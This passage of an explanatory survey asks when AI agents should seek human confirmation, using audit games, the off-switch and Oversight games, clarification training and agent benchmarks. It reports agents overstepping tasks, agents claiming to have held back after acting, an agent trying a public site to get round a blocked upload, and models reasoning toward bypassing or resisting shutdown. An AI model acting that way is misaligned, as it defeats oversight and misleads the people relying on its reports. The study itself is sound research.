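They also count severe punishment as a loss to the defender, since heavy fines can create a fearful workplace. That loss matters for a hospital disciplining its staff, but the payments company has little say in how severely a court punishes a fraudster in another country, so its main choice is how often to check.

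Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the problem to a large number of people who apply for benefits or credit and may misreport their circumstances. Their formula for the audit probability of a claim is

(payment − u) / penalty

where u is what a false claimant can still expect to gain. Claims that pay less than u need no audit. If the penalty is the payment plus a fixed fine, the probability rises with the amount claimed, as in the payment example.

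Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent between honesty and fraud will do whatever is worst for the auditor. If the payments agent checks at a rate of exactly 10.5%, a $400 forgery gains nothing on average, so a potential forger would be indifferent. That is a good reason for the agent to check slightly more often than the formula requires.

They also show that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the week's claims. This is convenient for a company that wants to publish a fixed schedule. But they assume a vast number of small claimants, none of whom can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims, so the result does not cover a gang that sends half of the week's invoices.

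### When the checks can run out

An agent that can make only a few checks a week also has to decide when to use them. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studied an inspector who has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period or series of events, such as earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the same contest as one between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

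In the simplest version, the smuggler makes at most one attempt, sees every inspection, and is always caught if the inspector checks on the day of the attempt. Suppose the finance team has time for one thorough review in a five-day week, and a forger planning a $400 theft can tell when the team has used it. According to von Stengel, the team should be equally likely to do the review on each of the first four days and 1 + b times as likely to do it on the last, where b is the penalty divided by the gain. With a penalty of $3,600, b is 3,600 / 400, or 9, so the chance of a review is about 7% on each day from Monday to Thursday and 71% on Friday.

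Friday needs such a high chance of review because a forger who waits until then can see whether the review has already happened, and will send the order only if it has. If an earlier day has a chance w of review, forging on that day gains $400 − $4,000w on average. Waiting for Friday gains $400 × (1 − Friday's chance) on average. The two are equal when Friday's chance is ten times w.

Even if the team uses the best schedule, the forger gains about $114 on average. If the forger couldn't see whether the team had used its review, the team could pick a day at random, and forging would lose $400 on average. Keeping past checks confidential therefore helps the team more here than any choice of schedule.

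Von Stengel solves a more general game with several inspections and several violations of different value. The inspector's best probabilities of inspecting depend only on how many periods and inspections are left, not on how many violations have already succeeded. This helps because a company often doesn't know which small frauds it has missed. But the result requires the penalty to be proportional to the gain, so with a fixed $3,600 penalty it applies only to payments of similar size.

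He also considers an inspector who publicly commits to a "roulette wheel" that decides when to inspect. The other side then breaks the rules only once the inspections have run out. In the five-day example, the review has a 29% chance of being used up before Friday. Checking each payment with a fixed probability avoids this problem because there is no quota to use up, provided the company can handle a few extra calls in a busy week.

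### Limits on running totals

A forger may send many small orders instead of one large one, but random checks already make this unattractive. If the agent calls to check about 10.5% of $400 orders, each forgery has a 10% chance of exposure. A forger who continues until caught will steal nine payments on average, worth $3,600, and then lose $3,600.

Although the forger gains nothing on average, the company has still lost $3,600. The agent can limit this loss by adding up what it has paid to a new account since the last successful check, and always calling if the next payment would take the total above $531. At most one $400 payment could then go to the account without a call. The company also needs a limit across all new accounts, since the same person may control several of them.

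Card and online payments in Europe already work like this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) generally requires strong customer authentication, an identity challenge that uses at least two independent proofs. The British version of its chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* lets providers skip this for remote payments of up to €30 if, for example, the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100. Under that condition, a thief could spend at most €130 before the next challenge.

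A limit on the running total is also a fixed rule that forgers can learn, so random checks are still necessary below it. The limit caps the losses that those checks fail to prevent.

### When the opponent adapts to each answer

The ordinary sequential test assumes that each answer has a known probability. This may not be true if a forger can see how earlier calls went and prepare for the next one. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each known probability with a range. Before each observation, an adversary who has seen all the previous ones picks any value in the range.

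Suppose the forger can raise the chance that a call confirms a bad instruction to at most 20%, and that calls confirm good instructions at least 90% of the time. The agent bases its likelihood ratios on the worst case, 20% and 90%. A confirmation then multiplies the odds of a bad instruction by 0.22, and a failure to confirm multiplies them by 8. To keep the chance of paying a bad instruction below one in a thousand, the agent needs five confirmations in a row, compared with three at the usual rates of 5% and 98%.

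This works because the agent is in effect betting that the instruction is good. It starts with $1, and each confirmation multiplies its money by 4.5 while each failure divides it by 8. If the instruction is bad and the forger succeeds the full 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1. If the forger succeeds less often, the average is lower. With a bad instruction, the money therefore never grows on average, however the forger reacts to earlier answers, so the chance that it ever reaches $1,000 is at most one in a thousand.

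With more than two possible answers, the closest pair can depend on which error the agent is guarding against, so Modak and colleagues' test keeps two running ratios. They prove that no test has a better trade-off between errors and observations as the number of observations grows. For a payments agent that makes five calls, the limit on errors matters more because it holds for any number of calls.

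However, the test works only if the ranges for good and bad instructions do not overlap. It therefore gives no protection against a deceived clerk at the supplier, who confirms a forged account as readily as a real one.

### When the opponent waits for the testing to end

Even a correct conclusion can go out of date as soon as the agent acts on it. Suppose a company tests a new fraud filter by checking its decisions by phone, and plans to stop calling once it has confirmed that the filter catches at least 80% of forgeries. If forgers can follow the results, they know when the calls will stop and can change their methods then, leaving the company to rely on a filter that no longer works.

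Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study this problem as a series of practice games. A player tries a strategy against an opponent that learns. The player decides when to stop practicing, then either adopts the strategy for the next game or gives up. The player wants at most a small chance, say 5%, of adopting a strategy whose chance of winning has already fallen below the target.

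They prove that no rule can achieve this and still reliably adopt good strategies if its stopping time depends only on results the opponent can see. An opponent that never changes looks the same for the first 50 games as one that changes right after game 50, so the player is equally likely to stop at game 50 against either. Stopping there is a mistake against the opponent that changes, so the player may do it at most 5% of the time. The same limit applies to every other game. But an opponent that can see when the player will stop can always change at the worst moment. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to adopt the strategy doesn't help, because the opponent still knows when the toss will come.

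The stopping time must therefore depend on something private. Lyu and Xu's rule works like this:

1. The player draws a secret number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. After each game, the player updates a likelihood ratio that measures the evidence that the strategy beats its target.
3. The ratio has a cap. Whenever a win would push it above the cap, the player adds the excess to a running total.
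4. When the total reaches the secret number, the player stops and adopts the strategy. If the games run out first, the player gives up.

Even an opponent who knows the whole procedure except the secret number never knows of a moment when stopping is likely, because no single game can add more than 0.05 to the total. The rule also assumes that once the strategy falls below its target, it stays below it for as long as the player keeps using the strategy.

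In an ordinary sequential test, cutting the permitted error from 5% to 0.5% takes about 1.8 times as many observations. With this kind of privacy, it takes ten times as many, and Lyu and Xu prove that no other method can avoid this growth. Suppose the filter really catches 82.5% of forgeries and the target is 80%. By their theorem, the number of trials needed for a 5% error is somewhere between 320 and about 205,000. Even 320 real forgeries would take most companies years to collect.

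A company could run that many trials with simulated attacks, though real forgers may adapt differently. For the payments agent, it is simpler for the company to always keep calling about a random share of the payments that the filter passes. It will then eventually notice when forgers change their methods.

### Where random checks make sense

Users like to know when an agent will interrupt them. If the payments agent queries one $400 invoice and pays an identical one without asking, the manager may think it is faulty. The company can reduce this problem by explaining the policy and randomising calls to suppliers instead of prompts to the manager. Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, also note that ordinary database users are better off with fewer warnings.

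The complaint that random checks fall on honest people is harder to answer. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that the vast majority of those inspected are obeying the rules, and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. If deterrence works perfectly, everyone the agent checks is honest. At a rate of 14%, the agent would make 140 calls per 1,000 small payments and fail to confirm about three legitimate payments. Those suppliers would wait longer for their money because of forgers they have nothing to do with. A quick second check would limit the delay, and a random draw at least doesn't single out suppliers who seem unusual.

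The most serious weakness of deterrence is that it only works on attackers with something to lose. If F is really $1,000, the agent has to check 30% of $400 payments to deter forgery, and a forger facing the 10.5% rate would gain $260 on average. If F is only $20, even calling to verify every payment would not deter a $400 forgery. An attacker who wants to damage the company and doesn't care about the money may not respond to F at all. A 14% checking rate would then let about 87% of the forgeries through.

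F. Chen and colleagues criticise models in which the defender commits to a strategy, because these models assume perfect information about attackers. They propose a strategy that controls an attacker's average gain whatever the attacker does. But their strategy still relies on estimates from past data of what attackers gain and lose. It also works only if the same attacker returns many times, because a company has no chance to respond to a forger who makes a single attempt.

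For these reasons, random checks should decide only the cases where a mistake is cheap. With the numbers in the example, the company could publish this policy for payments to new accounts:

| Payment | Policy |
|---|---|
| Under $531, and within the running total | 14% chance of a call |
| $531 to $68,400, or above the running total | Always call |
| Above $68,400 | Always call two independent people |

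Only the random draw that decides which of the smallest payments to check has to stay secret. Ordinary software should make the draw, because an email might influence a language model's choice. The company should also count the forgeries it finds among small payments. If forgeries make up more than about 6.6% of $400 orders, deterrence has failed and the agent should call about every $400 order. Adversaries may also try to overload the people who review requests, so any request the reviewers don't have time for should wait rather than go through.

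## Giving the agent a reason to ask

A checking policy works only if the agent follows it. An agent whose sole aim is to get invoices paid has a reason to skip a phone call that might stop a payment. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would accept a person's veto because doing so serves its own aim.

### The off-switch game

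A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot wants to maximise U but doesn't know what it is. The person knows U but can't write down a formula for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can describe the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

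Waiting is a confirmation. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Without asking, the robot can get the average value of U by acting or zero by switching off. Its gain from waiting is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information again, with the person's decision as the answer.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and waits, the average rises by 4 to 6, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones.

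Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain also depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence about U. If the robot believed the switch was triggered at random half the time, waiting would yield only 1 and it would do better to act.

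For the $40,000 payment, refusing corresponds to switching off. Compared with refusing, a good payment gains $800 and a bad one loses $40,000, so paying loses $1,240 on average. Waiting for a manager who always knew whether the payment was good would gain $760 on average, which is the value of an infallible check.

### People who make mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for a person who sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the person errs at rate e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. In the example, waiting then yields

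0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than the 2 from acting as long as e is below 40%. The limit falls as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Yield from acting | Yield from waiting, if the person errs 20% of the time | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 10% |
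| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | None |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the person. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

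An overconfident robot may act when it should wait. If it believes it is 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, and the person errs 20% of the time, it will act and get 2 on average, when waiting would have yielded 4. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were even more overconfident.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing a worthwhile action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

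They also consider a person whose mistakes are mostly about small matters. The probability that this person allows the action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, the person errs 12% of the time when U is +10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is +1 or −1. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

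σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

The first part is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions respond strongly to U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of plainly dangerous commands, so people can be unreliable even when a mistake would be serious. Suppose the finance manager approved bad payments at the same rate and approved every good one. Asking would then yield $760 − 0.864 × $2,000, or about −$968, so the agent should refuse without asking. Asking is better than refusing only if the manager approves fewer than 38% of bad payments.

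The basic game also leaves out any loss caused by asking. With a 20% error rate, waiting in the original example is worth 2 more than acting, so asking is not worthwhile if it causes a loss of more than 2.

Another weakness is that the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, investigate for itself and then decide. A payments agent has another source if it can search the company's files.

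In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuilt the model so that the robot first learns from the person's past choices. They object that Wängberg and colleagues represent human error as sometimes picking the worse option on purpose. In their own model, the person makes mistakes because similar options are hard to tell apart. They still conclude that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

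### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game has one decision, but a working agent faces a long series of them, and the person can't review them all. In October 2025 Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, proposed a version with many steps. At each step, a trained model proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses at the same moment whether to trust or oversee:

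| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati assume that the person can't stop an agent that chooses to act, because they want to study agents for which forced intervention is impossible or too expensive. Safety then depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask.

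Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the person is no worse off. It relies on two assumptions:

- There is a shared score that tracks both players' incentives. When either player alone changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the shared score.
- Apart from the shared score, the person never benefits from being asked more often.

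If the agent gains by switching from asking to acting, the shared score rises by the same amount. The person's payoff changes by that amount plus any change in a separate part, which the second assumption ensures does not fall. The person therefore gains at least as much as the agent.

The guarantee depends mostly on these assumptions. The simplest way to meet them is to give the agent and the person the same reward, but then anything that helps the agent helps the person by definition. The hard part is building an agent that shares the person's aims. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's private reward adds or subtracts at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. That limit can be high. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, it is 40.

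In their first experiment, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. Both players lose 50 points if the agent enters the lava, 0.1 if it asks and 0.1 if the person oversees. At a step where the proposed move leads into lava, the shared payoffs are therefore as follows, leaving out a small charge for every step:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

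The players do best if the agent asks and the person oversees. But if the agent never asks and the person always trusts, neither can improve the outcome by changing alone, because a question that nobody reviews carries a penalty of 0.1 and prevents nothing. The theory guarantees only that the players' learning method settles on a stable outcome, which could be this bad one.

In the experiment, the share of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end the players were using oversight at about 28% of steps. The simulated person had no special skill and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones.

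The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one to play the agent and one to play the person:

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
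| Simulated person oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These results show that the two players can learn to coordinate without messaging each other about their plans. They are weak evidence of how well the method would work in an office, because the scenarios had only two or three risky steps on average, the training reward already reflected which steps were risky, and the simulated person never got tired.

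### When a question serves as a warning

In the off-switch game, only the person has private information, but an agent that has inspected a warehouse or read a company's files may also know something the person doesn't. Overman and Bayati cite later work on the game showing that private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even if it shares the person's aims.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines both kinds of private knowledge in a successor to the Oversight Game. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the human operator can't see from the floor. To her, the grab is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is faulty.

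The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it. If she treats a question from the robot as routine, her estimate won't change and she will still allow the grab. The robot can predict this, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

The outcome is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong. The operator then learns from the question that the bracket is faulty, and she stops the grab. The robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents, and estimates a 50% chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grab. Averaged over sound and faulty brackets, this understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

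An operator who ignores what the robot's question implies will step in only if she already thinks the chance of a fault is above 34%. If she treats the question as a warning, her earlier estimate no longer matters, and the robot should ask whenever there is more than a 12% chance that she would want to stop.

Tong suggests keeping questions scarce so that they remain informative. In the example, the operator should take a question seriously only if it raises the chance of a fault above 34%. If 3% of brackets are faulty and the robot asks about all of these, it can ask about no more than 6% of the sound ones. Beyond that, even a fully alert operator would be right to approve its requests without considering them. Approval fatigue therefore has a rational counterpart, in which people stop taking requests seriously because they have learned that most are uninformative.

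Over repeated rounds, an operator can learn from accidents that the robot's grabs are dangerous. The robot can also ask even though she will ignore the first question, so that she takes the danger seriously from the next round on. Tong does not work out the best way to combine learning from accidents with asking.

The robot in this model can only ask or stay silent, but a language-model agent can also explain why it is asking, which should convey much more. If a payments agent writes "We have never paid this account", the manager doesn't have to guess what its question implies.

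### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to shape this behaviour with written principles. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, such as an instruction to stop an action, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. It argues that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. An agent that accepted this would not act on its confidence alone, whereas the off-switch game gives a confident agent no reason to wait.

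That principle covers how an agent responds when someone tries to stop it. Whether it should pause unprompted is mostly a matter of judgement, which Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to strict rules. They warn that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. They also think training a model to follow a narrow rule can change its character more broadly. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. A rule to confirm everything could plausibly have a similar effect.

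But they accept that firm rules make sense when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a rule would encourage people to manipulate the model. A large payment to a new bank account meets all three conditions.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what people want, which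 could spare users some clarifying questions.

Written principles don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is deciding whether to interrupt someone about a payment that is probably fine.

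### Training a model to ask useful questions

A developer can also reward a model for asking well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a method called CIGAsk. They trained small models to answer questions about documents, including some questions with more than one reading. For example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask the user a question before it answers. During training, a second language model plays the user and is given the intended meaning.

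The reward has three parts:

1. The model scores up to 1 point for the quality of its final answer.
2. It earns a reward for each question, depending on how useful the reply is. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms, within limits. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the question earns about 0.42 points.
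3. It gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 points for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for answering a clear request directly.

The table compares methods based on the same model on 1,952 financial questions:

| Method | Answer quality (0 to 1) | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
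| Instructed to answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Instructed to ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed to choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

A model told to decide for itself whether to ask questions did so more often when requests were clear than when they were ambiguous. Its questions could also be too vague. In the carryforward example, a prompted model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

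Even so, probably around 60% of the model's questions were unnecessary. About 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, the model would ask for clarification on 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones out of every thousand.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each one did:

| Reward | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
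|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| No reward for useful replies | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| No reward for asking at the right time | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer quality only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |

A model rewarded only for good answers hardly ever asks questions. The reward for timing makes it ask much more often, while the reward for useful replies mainly improves its questions. Using the frozen copy to score the questions also matters, because when the model in training scored its own, answer quality fell to 0.61 and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

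The sizes of the rewards determine how sure the model has to be before it asks. Let p be the chance that a request is ambiguous, b the bonus for asking about an ambiguous request, m the penalty for not asking about one and n the penalty for a needless question. Considering the timing reward alone, asking is better when

p > n / (b + m + n)

In CIGAsk, all three values are 0.3, so the threshold is one in three. Raising them equally doesn't change the threshold. If the designer also gave 0.3 points for answering a clear request directly, the threshold would rise to one in two and the model would ask less often.

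Neither threshold would suit the payments agent, which should start calling about the $40,000 payment at about 0.07% and refuse without calling above 28%. If it followed CIGAsk's timing reward alone, it would not call in any of the cases where a call is worthwhile. To make it start calling at 0.07%, the bonus and the penalty for a missed call would have to add up to about 1,400 times the penalty for a needless call. The right ratio also varies with payment size, so an agent cannot learn to account for the stakes from a fixed reward.

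The simulated user can also distort the reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent and ask the user questions on its behalf. They warn that if the simulated user reveals everything in reply to a vague question, the model earns a high reward without learning to ask anything specific. Their simulated user therefore gives details only when a question is specific and relevant.

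This training substantially reduced needless interruptions, cutting the number of questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. The agent also completed slightly more tasks, 17.8% compared with 14.9% with the untrained questioner and 15.4% with no questioner. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that a language model judged to be well written, the questioner asked 2.9 per task and the agent completed only 13.2% of tasks.

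Both methods reward information about the right answer or the user's goal, so, like rules based on entropy, they don't account for how much harm a mistake could do. They also assume that the user is honest and knows the answer. A model trained this way could learn to ask good questions about an ambiguous invoice and still act on a fraudster's reply.

### Instructions, habits and gates

The payments company could get its agent to call suppliers by writing an instruction, by using a model trained to make such checks, or by adding a gate. A gate is software outside the model that blocks an action until a condition is met, such as a recorded phone confirmation of the new account.

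| | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The company can change it in minutes | The model may lose it or misjudge when it applies |
| Trained habit | It can cover situations nobody listed | It works most of the time, and the company usually can't retrain the model |
| Gate | It doesn't depend on the model's memory, confidence or aims | It acts only on what software can recognise |

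Compaction can remove a written instruction, as probably happened to Yue's. A trained habit is part of the model itself, so compaction can't delete it. But a trained agent may still sometimes fail to ask, and for large payments even a small failure rate is expensive. Paying the $40,000 without calling costs an extra $1,875 on average, so each percentage point of skipped calls costs the company $18.75 per email, almost twice the price of a call. If the agent skipped calls as often as the CIGAsk model failed to ask about ambiguous requests, the cost would be about $240 per email.

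A gate would prevent that loss, because software can easily check whether an account is new and how large the payment is. Software can't detect that the manager meant a different invoice, so the agent still has to notice the ambiguity and ask. The gate also has the weaknesses of whatever check it requires. If it relies on a tired manager's approval, it will let through most of the requests the manager doesn't read.

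The agent's motives still matter when there is a gate. If the agent is certain that a payment is good, the gate is only an obstacle to it, and it may look for a way around, much as Claude tried a public site when an upload to an internal drive failed. An agent that is properly unsure has a reason to want the answer. The gate also protects the company when the agent is sure but wrong.

The company should therefore use a gate for final actions that software can identify, such as payments of $531 or more to new accounts. It can rely on the model's training to spot unclear requests, and on written instructions for details such as whom to call. The gate has to cover every tool that can move money, and it should hold any payment that has no record of the call.

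## Testing whether an agent asks at the right times

A company has to test its agent to find out whether it asks at the right times, and any single score can mislead. Suppose a test contains 1,000 payments. One hundred are $40,000 orders to new accounts, five of which are bad. The other 900 are $300 payments to known accounts, all of them good. A question costs $10 and always gets the right answer, and a wrongful refusal costs $800. Here is how five imaginary agents would do:

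| Agent | Bad payments made | Good payments refused | Questions per payment | Questions that changed the action | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everything | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | $200,000 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 995 | 0 | – | $796,000 |
| Asks about everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5% | $10,000 |
| Asks about 100 small payments and pays the rest | 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% | $201,000 |
| Asks about the 100 large orders | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 95% | $1,000 |

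Three of the agents have no misses, but their losses range from $1,000 to $796,000. The last two ask equally often, but one loses 201 times as much as the other. False alarms also need to be split into needless questions, which cost $10 each, and wrongful refusals, which cost $800 each. An agent that asks about everything and an agent that refuses everything both produce 995 false alarms.

A tester can find the share of questions whose answers changed the agent's action by rerunning the agent from the point where it asked, without giving it the answer. If it gets no answer, the agent should refuse the $40,000 orders, so each of the 95 confirmations changes a refusal into a payment. The answers about small payments don't change what the agent does.

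The table's figures are based on reviewers always answering correctly. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers, the agent that asks about everything would probably make four of the five bad payments and lose $170,000. A test that only recorded whether the agent asked would still show no misses.

### Agents notice a missing target more than high stakes

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents handle vague instructions. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The researchers worded every job in 32 ways, giving 2,208 instructions. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a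 shared or production system. The right action and the agent's environment stay the same across all versions of a job.

The agents ran without approval prompts, and software compared the system's state before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user wanted and nothing else. The agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required.

| Software and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question |
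|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also overstepped the most. A benchmark that counted only completed jobs would rank it first.

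Vague targets reduced safe successes the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but they acted about as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), even though an answer is more useful when a mistake would spread. The test of stakes is weaker than the test of targets because the instructions had only two levels of stakes. The models tested are also small or have newer versions.

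The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions.

### Pairing each case for action with a case for restraint

Like Shang and colleagues' test, *AgentAbstain* uses pairs of near-identical tasks, with 263 pairs in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in one way that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random with probability r scores r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

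| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same score but tend to make opposite mistakes. To compare them for a particular job, a company can put the error rates into a formula:

expected loss per instruction = pmL + (1 − p)fK + qc

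Here m is the share of bad instructions the agent carries out, f the share of good ones it refuses, q the number of questions it asks per instruction, and c the loss from each question. As before, p is the chance that an instruction is bad, L the stakes, and K the loss from a wrongful refusal.

If both models made these errors on the $40,000 orders, Gemini would lose about $764 per order and Claude about $599. Gemini would do slightly worse than an agent that refused every order. With $5,000 bills, Gemini would lose less than Claude, about $159 compared with $231. These figures exclude the cost of questions. The formula uses the company's own rate of bad instructions because half the tasks in a paired test require restraint, while far fewer real tasks do.

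The models were no more careful when they could change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem appeared partway through, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output and went ahead anyway, so better lookups would not have prevented them. Testers should also compare the agent's reply with its record of actions, because in 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back.

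*AgentAbstain* treats a refusal and a question as equally good, so its score doesn't show whether the agent asked anything useful.

### Whether agents ask about what matters

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of missing information lead agents to ask. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks by making the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the rules either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. Each version was attempted three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

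| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

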